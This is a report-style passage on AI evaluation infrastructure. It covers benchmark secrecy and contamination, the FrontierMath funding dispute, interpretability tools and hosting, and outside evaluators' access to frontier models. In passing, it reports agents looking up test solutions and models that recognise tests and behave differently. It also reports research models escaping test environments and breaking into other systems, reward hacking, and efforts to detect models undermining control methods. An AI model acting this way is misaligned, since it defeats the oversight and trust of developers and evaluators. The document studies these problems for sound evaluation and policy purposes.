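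## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

Test builders can keep a test useful for longer by keeping some of its questions secret, but then fewer people can check or use those questions. Free legal information services face a milder form of this choice. BAILII lets anyone read a judgment without registering but does not allow copying of the whole collection.

### Bulk copying of legal databases

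BAILII counted 3.0 million downloads in 2022, 6.9 million in 2023 and 18.6 million in 2024. Page views grew far less, from 108 million to 148 million, and fell in 2023 while downloads more than doubled. Bots that download documents without browsing could produce this pattern, but so could a change in how BAILII counts downloads, or lawyers saving more judgments to use with their own AI tools. BAILII presents the figures as growth in use and does not mention bots, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to them.

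BAILII nevertheless describes itself on its home page as "a site for people, not bots". According to its *Reproduction and Copyright*, BAILII blocks entire domains that use automated tools without permission, until somebody provides a proper explanation. The blocks also affect some ordinary readers. BAILII advises them to turn off any VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another computer.

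The rule keeps the site available for human readers, and BAILII also has a financial reason for it. BAILII's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the charity needs usage statistics to keep its sponsors, and that copies held elsewhere reduce those figures. BAILII has made at least one exception, letting University of Oxford researchers download more than 400,000 cases, according to Law360's *Oxford Researchers Approved For AI Review Of 400K Cases*.

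In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway AI, a Vancouver company that charges a monthly subscription for AI legal research. CanLII alleged that Caseway had broken its terms of use and infringed its copyright by systematically copying 3.5 million records from CanLII's free site. CanLII also claimed that Caseway had ignored a demand to stop (So, 2026, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*).

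The two sides settled in March 2026 on confidential terms. BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute* reported that Caseway described the outcome as a move away from using lawsuits to slow technology. CanLII made no comment beyond a short joint statement. Zhang and Wang note in *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* that no court tested the allegations. Other LIIs therefore still don't know whether a court would enforce terms of use like CanLII's against an AI company, or how much of a collection of public documents it would treat as the institute's own work.

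The National Archives instead uses a licence that lets anyone copy and republish judgments from its Find Case Law database, even commercially, without asking. "Computational analysis" needs separate permission. The National Archives' *When you need permission* defines this as searching the records in bulk with software to identify, extract or enrich their contents, which includes training an AI model on them. Applying is free, but *How to get permission* says applicants must complete the 29-question form in one session.

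The licence exists mainly to protect the personal data in judgments, according to The National Archives' *National Archives Find Case Law*. Legislation contains much less personal data, and statutes are available in machine-readable form under an open licence, according to The National Archives' *Bulk data availability and access to case law*. HMCTS (2026), the courts service for England and Wales, requires anyone who wants to analyse its court lists by computer to have a licence like the one for judgments.

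The National Archives' *Find case law licenses*, an undated reply to a freedom of information request, reports 40 licences granted and one application refused. Most licences last five years, but those for higher-risk uses last only one. The licensees include BAILII, the commercial publisher LexisNexis and many AI start-ups. The reply mentions no inspections. Staff keep a list of licensees, contact them before their licences expire, and email them when a court has a judgment taken down.

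The form may have put some people off, and these figures would not include them, but the licence seems to work more as a register than as a barrier. An evaluation service could do the same with its published results by offering a bulk download to anyone who registers. This would spare its website repeated automated visits and let the service notify those users when it corrects a score.

### How test questions leak

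Copying leaves a judgment as useful as before, but contamination can make a test question worthless.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, and none of that text had been in the prompt.

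Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and even copied a misspelling in one of them. It also reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and less than 1 percent of GSM8K. The experimenters then recalculated each model's score:

adjusted score = correct answers to questions that did not leak ÷ all questions.

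Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question without seeing it beforehand. However, it misses answers that a model remembers but doesn't recite.

Grading rules can leak as well. One task in Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, is to arrange a tune for four voices. The task's instructions omit the vocal ranges that the grading software checks, but when the experimenters asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An AI judge found possible cases of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous Kimi model.

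Other checks for contamination can give false alarms. Evaluators often reword a test and see whether a model's score drops. *CleanScore* (2026) found that on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rewording alone produced a gap of about 0.21 for models that had not trained on the test. An evaluator therefore needs to run the same check on a clean model for comparison.

Publishing questions does not always inflate scores, either. *GIM* (2026) compared the results of 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of one test. The two parts ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public questions. Developers may not have had time to train on those questions, but the result is a good reason to measure contamination rather than assume it.

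Secrecy also prevents only one kind of leak, training on the questions themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes four other ways a score can become inflated. A model may have been trained on the article a question was based on, or on the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have been trained on so many similar questions that a new one requires little reasoning. An agent can also find the answer during the test. Agents taking Terminal-Bench have been caught looking up solutions online, and the benchmark now gives such attempts a score of zero and requires full logs of every pass.

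### Four ways to publish a test

| Design | What outsiders can check | What a developer could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Every question, answer and scoring rule | Training on the answers, deliberately or by accident |
| Public with a held-out part | The public part, and whether models do worse on the rest | Training on the public part and advertising only that score |
| Fully private | The scores and whatever the owner discloses | Privileged access, or questions recorded during earlier runs |
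| Regularly replaced | Old questions after they retire | Practising on old questions, or training on current ones before the next change |

SWE-bench Verified shows how badly a fully public test can leak. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's ID number, could reproduce details of the problem and the exact lines of code that the fix had changed. OpenAI recommends putting tests behind a password and adding a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. These measures protect against accidental training on the test, but not against a developer who ignores the string.

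A private test becomes less private the first time an evaluator runs it on a developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. The evaluator then has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or use them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running open-weight models on its own machines, but most leading models are not open-weight.

Replacing questions limits the damage from both kinds of exposure, though somebody still has to check the new ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes new questions automatically. The paper also reports a contamination test in which three leading models were asked to fill in hidden parts of multiple-choice questions. The models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks.

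### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of unpublished mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days to solve. Leading models solved less than 2 percent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test only after that announcement.

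Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

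Epoch AI also needed permission to name its funder. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not bar it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that the funder was an AI company, and many of them did not know. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

Epoch AI's account of the held-out set also changed. Fortune (2025) quoted an associate director who described a set that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI then clarified that it was still finishing the set and that OpenAI would see the questions. In his blog post *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement and argued that OpenAI should have had to face problems that nobody there had seen in advance.

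His objection has some merit. A developer without the solutions cannot train a model on the official answers, but it could hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train the model on similar ones. A held-out set of this kind can reveal memorised answers, but not every advantage a developer gains from seeing the questions.

Later results provide a limited check. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that the model solved 52 percent of those problems and 42 percent of the held-out ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 55 percent of the held-out problems and 25 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

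The held-out part was too small to settle the matter. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares solved in the two parts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems, then

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For the easier tiers, the margin is about 15 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 problems in each part. A builder who wants a held-out set to reveal moderate contamination should plan for hundreds of questions and assign them to the two parts at random.

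Keeping the problems private also made mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the problems. Publishing them might have helped, though OpenAI also took about 18 months to report the full extent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which was public.

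After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the start. FrontierMath's page now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also kept sole ownership of a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its problems have no known solutions, so there are no answers to leak, and a program checks each model's proposed solution. Epoch AI offers these checking programs for sale to anyone, although OpenAI is the only buyer so far (*FrontierMath*). Epoch AI retires a problem when somebody solves it (*About FrontierMath*).

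A related benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), publishes everything. Its 68 mathematical problems were all unsolved in August 2026, and software checks the proofs. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17. Epoch AI can leave those out when it tests models trained after the solutions appeared, but the benchmark could lose a quarter of its problems in less than three months. The method also requires answers that a program can check without knowing them in advance, so it would not work for judging whether a refusal in Telugu still helps the user.

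### Tests with dangerous content

Some tests should stay private even if contamination is not a concern. A test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon may include questions and answers that would also help them do it. Nobody can take such material back after publishing it, so delaying its release does not solve the problem.

When a test contains dangerous material, the service can still publish the subjects covered, the number of questions, the scoring method and the results in broad terms. Only a few vetted people should see the questions, the reference answers and the models' full replies. Specialists outside the service should help decide which material is dangerous enough to need this protection, because withholding a test as dangerous could also keep people from noticing that it was badly made. A small public service might reasonably leave this work to a government institute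 with secure facilities.

### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

Critics object that readers must accept a private test's results without evidence. *IBIB* (2026), a test of business AI systems, comes from employees of a company that sells such systems, and they concede that their private questions are "unfalsifiable by the reader". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company selling both training data and evaluations has a reason to design tests that favor its clients, and suggests that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that only the owner of a private test controls who can take it, how its questions change and how answers are scored.

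An independent custodian could answer part of this objection by holding the questions, running the tests and treating every developer alike. FrontierMath shows that the custodian should also own the questions, or at least be free to show them to auditors. Outside specialists could then inspect the whole test under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they found. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but that person would have less reason to mislead them than a developer or its contractor.

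Published samples let readers judge the questions for themselves. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. If 42 percent of a test's questions contain errors, the chance that a random sample of 12 contains none is

0.58¹² ≈ 0.0014,

or about 1 in 700. Even a small sample would almost certainly reveal a test that bad, provided readers had the expertise to spot the errors. But if only 5 percent of the questions were faulty, a sample of 12 would miss them all more than half the time. The owner might also choose its best questions, so somebody else should draw the sample.

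Releasing the test later gives outsiders the most complete check, because they can examine every question behind an old score. To show that the questions haven't changed in the meantime, the owner can publish a digital fingerprint of the test at the start, a short code calculated from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. However, a regulator or buyer may have acted on a faulty score long before the release.

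For most subjects, a public service could combine these methods by writing 400 questions, publishing a random half and holding back the rest for a year. It would then publish the held-out half and replace it with 200 new questions. Outsiders could eventually check everything, and the service would know in advance how many questions it had to pay for each year.

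## Running shared interpretability tools

A test, whether public or secret, examines only a model's answers. With interpretability tools, an evaluator could examine the model's internal workings to investigate, for instance, why it refuses a request in English but agrees to it in Telugu. The best-known public tools are all less than five years old, and several depend on a few people and short-term funding.

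### Changing three numbers inside a model

A language model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer calculates new lists from the old ones, and after the last layer the model scores every possible next word. Researchers call the numbers in these lists activations, and a single position in a list a neuron.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. An evaluator could repeat it in three steps:

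1. Run the model on the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". Record the activations at one point in a middle layer, and the word the model predicts next.
2. Run it again, but set three neurons at that point (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 when the model reaches the last word.
3. Compare the two predictions. The model now produces "lie" instead of "truth".

The three neurons affect how the model finishes this sentence, but they may have nothing to do with dishonesty in general. The evaluator would need to try many other sentences. Setting other groups of three neurons to 10 would also help show whether any large disturbance has a similar effect.

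Neurons are hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of simpler patterns, called features:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern and each f is its strength at that moment. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Google DeepMind's recommended autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are typically active. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They can also increase its strength. When Google DeepMind did this with some "pirate" features, Gemma's answer changed from an explanation that it had no personal preferences to a claim that it loved plundering for treasure.

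### What a public service has to supply

Researchers need code that can record and change a model's activations. Neel Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library after leaving the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI developer. In a note published with it, he recalls being extremely frustrated by the open-source tools available to independent researchers. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, later took over as main maintainer and explained in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the role was part-time at first.

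In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 to pay for two months of his work on TransformerLens. Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding* shows that $30,000 would have paid him for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public code repositories, including some from Meta, relied on the library. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer eventually raised enough to work full time until the end of 2025. He then had to step back, and Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026. It is unclear who pays for the work now.

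Meyer spent much of that time making the library easier to maintain. Earlier versions contained a rewritten copy of every model they supported, so adding a model took a lot of work and could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that uses each model's original code and needs only a small adapter for each type of model. The library now supports about 9,000 models, up from about 200.

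A newer library, NNsight, works with any model written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. It can also run experiments on a remote computer, so researchers can study models too large for their own machines. David Bau's group at Northeastern University develops both NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts large open-weight models for other researchers on computers at the University of Illinois.

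The NSF, which also helps fund the Protein Data Bank, pays for both. It announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024 and has released the money in stages. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, and the grant runs until 30 April 2028.

Shared autoencoders save researchers from each having to train their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, far more than a small research group could manage. Google pays for this itself, so the work doesn't depend on a grant, but Google has no obligation to do the same for its next models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.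 Google has since released Gemma 4, and the autoencoders for it on Neuronpedia come from an outside researcher, David Chanin.

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can search for a model's features, read the passages that activate them, and turn them up or down as the model runs. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023. In an early post about Neuronpedia, he wrote that his first grant lasted three months and that he paid for some of the servers himself. He then received a year of support from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund. In a later appeal on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers*, he said he was working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job alone.

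Lin's organisation, Decode Research, now runs Neuronpedia and maintains SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but it still depends heavily on Lin. When the colleague with the research background left, a funder commenting on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode research projects* was relieved that Chanin was willing to step in.

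| Tool | Started by | Maintained by | Who pays | When the money ends | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer | Donors in 2025; unclear since | The 2025 money lasted until December | Version 3.0 released in April |
| NNsight | Northeastern University | The NDIF team | NSF | April 2028 | Code updated in May |
| NDIF | Northeastern University, with the University of Illinois | The NDIF team | NSF | April 2028 | Open to researchers with a US connection |
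| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google | Google decides | Covers models up to Gemma 3 |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Decode Research | Foundations, donors and Anthropic | Unclear | New software released in August |

Neuronpedia would be the easiest of these services for someone else to take over, because anyone can now run a copy. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of its code and more than 4 terabytes of data. Lin postponed most new features for two months to prepare the release. A builder should allow for a similar delay or publish the code from the start.

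### How researchers share one running model

Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models NDIF offers, has 405 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, it needs about 810 gigabytes of memory. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 processors and six smaller servers. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes between them, so a single copy of the model would fill most of NDIF's best server. Researchers therefore have to share it:

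1. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop. NNsight downloads an outline of the model without its weights.
2. NNsight converts the experiment into a list of operations: which activations to read, what to do with them, and where to put the results.
3. It sends the list to NDIF, which passes it to the servers where the model is already loaded.
4. The model processes the researcher's text, and the servers carry out the operations at the right points along the way.
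5. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

For the "truth" experiment, the researcher would send a short sentence and an instruction to change three numbers, and get back the model's scores for the next word. The change applies only to that run, so other researchers still get the original model. Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, lets researchers run any code inside a model. That is more flexible, but it isn't safe to share, and each user needs a separate copy of the model.

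Sharing a model that is already in memory saves loading time. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B on a dedicated machine, then a third of a second to run a standard experiment. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. With NDIF, the model was already loaded, and sending the request added roughly the same delay for every model size. In these tests, NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

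The larger saving comes from time when a rented machine would otherwise sit idle. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, budgeted $1.19 an hour for an A100 processor in about 2024. Two A100s with 80 gigabytes each could just hold Llama 3.1 70B, at $2.38 an hour. Suppose 20 researchers each kept the model loaded for 40 hours a week while they wrote code and studied results:

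20 × 40 × $2.38 = $1,904 a week.

One shared copy running day and night would cost

168 × $2.38 ≈ $400 a week.

At these prices sharing becomes cheaper with five researchers, provided they don't all run long experiments at once.

This leaves out the staff who run the service. NSF's $6.2 million over four years is about $1.5 million a year, enough to rent two A100s each for about 300 researchers on the same terms. It would cover only about 40 researchers using Llama 3.1 405B, which might need 16 A100s each. The comparison is rough, because NSF's money also pays for software and training, and may not include the full cost of the computers. Still, a public service should probably concentrate on the largest models and let researchers rent machines for the smaller ones.

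NDIF also limits its free computing to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Kenya's institute, for example, would need a US collaborator or the money to run NDIF's public code on its own machines. Any successor to NDIF would face the same costs of running the code if the NSF did not renew the grant in 2028.

### Open models as a substitute for closed ones

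All these tools need a model's weights, and the developers of the strongest models keep theirs private. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes that developers install similar software to let outsiders inspect a closed model without handing over the weights, but each developer could choose whether to do so.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but researchers have often studied much weaker models than they needed to. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 percent on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing would earn 25 percent. Far better open-weight models were available by the time of the survey in 2024, but they were expensive and hard to run.

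The technical obstacles have since become smaller. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying standard techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, in one night. Neuronpedia now includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Public hosting can still lag behind new models. NDIF's home page features Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, although NDIF (2025) recruited researchers to test a system for loading other models on request.

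Interpretability methods seem to carry over well between open and closed models. Anthropic traced the steps of a calculation inside its closed Claude 3.5 Haiku model, and Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* describes a public version of the method that works on Google's Gemma. It is less certain that specific findings from open models apply to closed ones. Neuron 394 in one model doesn't have the same meaning as neuron 394 in another, and two developers may train their models to refuse requests in quite different ways.

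Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's diagrams for Haiku alongside diagrams for Gemma. A reader can look for similarities but can't check them by running new experiments on Haiku. Size is also a problem, because some behaviour appears only in larger models.

An evaluator should therefore treat a finding from an open model as a hypothesis about closed ones. Finding the same mechanism in models from Meta, Google and DeepSeek would make the hypothesis more plausible. The evaluator could then predict how the mechanism would affect a model's answers and test that prediction on a closed model through black-box access. A correct prediction would be useful evidence, though a different mechanism could produce the same answers.

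### Doubts about the results

Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work, even on open models. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested ways of steering a model towards a chosen subject. It concluded that even simple baseline methods, such as adding an instruction to the prompt, did better than sparse autoencoders. A later paper argued that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

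Both papers could be right. A method may fail with one way of choosing features and succeed with another. If so, its value depends on whether researchers can tell in advance which choice will work. Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, compared sparse autoencoders to a microscope that still needs work. In a comment on his proposal with Clarke and colleagues, he wrote that researchers could not always tell real structure from "scratches on the lens".

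The software can also produce incorrect results. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) announced new software for Neuronpedia, compared its results on more than 50 models with those of other tools, and found incorrect outputs in several of them. Lin was testing his own product against its rivals, but the checking scripts are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

Methods also go out of fashion quickly. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference work on individual neurons, with a game in which players explained them. It switched to sparse autoencoders in 2024, added circuit tracing in 2025, and in 2026 added a method that translates activations into ordinary text. A five-year grant awarded in 2023 to explain individual neurons would have looked dated after a year.

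Public money is safer spent on things that any interpretability method needs, such as libraries, hosted models and a website that can display new kinds of results. Large sets of autoencoders are riskier to fund, because each set fits only one model and researchers may soon prefer another technique. A public service could leave those to developers, or pay for a small set when a study needs it. It should also pay for routine checks that its tools reproduce the original model's outputs, and ask the projects it supports to compare their results with a simple baseline.

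Maintaining a library costs much less than running NDIF. At the rate Meyer requested in 2025, two full-time maintainers would cost $120,000 a year, about 8 percent of NSF's average yearly commitment to NDIF. That rate is low for experienced programmers, but even doubling it would keep the total below a sixth of NSF's commitment.

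## Securing access to models

Outside evaluators cannot use interpretability tools, however well maintained, on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. The developer can also stop them from sending the model questions. Courts have much less freedom to withhold their judgments, because they have a duty to make them public. BAILII could keep publishing new judgments even after its government contract ended, but an evaluator that falls out with a developer may have no models left to test.

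Outsiders also cannot see some of the most important events. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece for the journal Science, Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

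### What each level of access can show

Partial access, often called grey-box access, lies between black-box and white-box access. A developer might share the model's probability for each possible next word, supply a version without the usual safeguards, or let the evaluator train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 kinds of information a developer could share. Many concern the company rather than the model, such as incident reports, board minutes and interviews with staff.

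| Access | A question it can help answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the public version refuse to help with a cyberattack? | What could the model do without its safeguards? |
| Partial | How much could it help an attacker if the safeguards failed? | What happens inside the model when it recognises a test? |
| White-box | Does its internal activity change when it recognises a test? | Has the company told the evaluator about all its models? |
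| Documents, logs and staff | Did the company follow its own rules before release? | Are the records complete? |

Black-box results also depend on how many questions the developer allows. If an evaluator makes n independent attempts to get a harmful answer and every one fails, then with 95 percent confidence

true rate of harmful answers < about 3/n.

If evaluators were capped at 300 attempts and saw no harmful answers, they still couldn't rule out a harmful-answer rate of up to 1 percent. With 30,000 attempts, that upper bound falls to 0.01 percent, but at that rate a product that handles a million similar requests could still give 100 harmful answers.

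The formula assumes that the model treats a test like any other conversation, which is no longer a safe assumption. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can recognise tests could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. Asking more questions would not solve this. Apollo argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access.

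Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Assurance | Length | Typical access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
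| Moderate | Months | Partial access, safety documents and interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
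| Very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | The company is keeping an agreement, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, limited assurance was the only level achievable. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommended moderate assurance as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Even a limited audit would cost more than BAILII spends in a year. A small public service would probably do better to run cheaper black-box tests on many models and save deeper access for questions that need it.

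### Routes to a model

Outside evaluators can get access to a model in six main ways. The table lists them roughly from least to most secure, although individual agreements vary.

| Route | Usual terms | How long it lasts | Rules on publishing | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | An account and a charge for use | While the account and the model last | Usually no advance review, but the terms of service apply | The developer |
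| Free credits | The same access without the bill | Until the credits run out or expire | Set by the offer | The developer or other donor |
| Research programme | An approved project, sometimes with extra access | Usually the length of the project | Set by the programme | The developer |
| Negotiated agreement | A private contract | Often weeks or months | Set by the contract, often with a review first | Whoever the contract allows |
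| Evaluators inside the company | Agreed access on site | Six weeks and four months in two OpenAI pilots | Public reports, with time for the company to respond | The developer decides whether to repeat it |
| Legal right | Powers set out in law | While the law remains in force | Set by law | Legislators or courts |

A public interface lets a newcomer start evaluating a model the same day without asking permission. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, based on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict accounts and block requests that might expose a safety problem.

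Credits reduce the cost of access but don't make it more secure. IrokoBench's five sets of credits, for example, each had their own expiry date. An evaluation service should therefore keep enough money to finish a round of tests at full price.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) contains a useful template for a research programme. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators and not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The code exempts models that are no riskier than ones already assessed.

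Negotiated agreements can cover more, including unreleased models. Their terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an evaluation. They recommend that a contract specify what the evaluator may examine, how it will store the information, and what would justify restricting or ending its access. An independent mediator should settle disputes quickly, since a developer could otherwise win by delaying until the model's release.

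The evaluator should also ask for written notice, time to finish tests under way, and the right to tell readers that access has ended. The developer could still refuse to renew access, but these terms would make the refusal harder to hide.

A service that compares several developers' models has several chances of losing access. Suppose it needs five developers, each with a 10 percent chance of withdrawing within a year, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all five is

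0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so the service would have about a 41 percent chance of losing at least one. It should design its comparisons to remain useful with a model missing. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a developer cannot delete copies that evaluators have already downloaded, although the licence still applies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Working inside a company gives evaluators deeper access but does not always make that access more secure. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Altman was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

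Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first evaluators. METR is a non-profit that studies how much AI models can do on their own, and Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for overseeing AI. The published protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure workplace, conversations with employees, disputes and publication.

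Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring to get unearned credit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them. The team will look for this during training, testing and OpenAI's own use of the models, and will check whether any reasoning about doing so would be visible.

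Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the team could not see some of the training logs, for example, it could say so. Without that right, readers could mistake a narrow investigation for a full one.

OpenAI keeps some influence over when outside assessors publish their results. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published seven principles for assessors in September, which include time for it to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests were poor, unless the report also contains sensitive details.

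Researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms do not amount to employee-level access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

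Transluce's six weeks are shorter than the months that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary for moderate assurance. Apollo's project comes closer, though its access is also limited to an agreed scope. Six weeks from Transluce's announcement is late December 2026, so it is too early to know what the pilots will find or whether OpenAI will repeat them.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

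Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that each one does not have to negotiate alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Its minimum conditions are, broadly, that evaluators have access to the systems they are assessing, have enough time and computing power, choose their own methods and conclusions, and tell readers how they worked. AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest.

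Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 can publish a completed checklist with their results. METR did this for a May 2026 report that covered OpenAI's models. The checklist helps readers compare evaluations, but AEF-1 is voluntary and cannot require a developer to give any evaluator access to its models.

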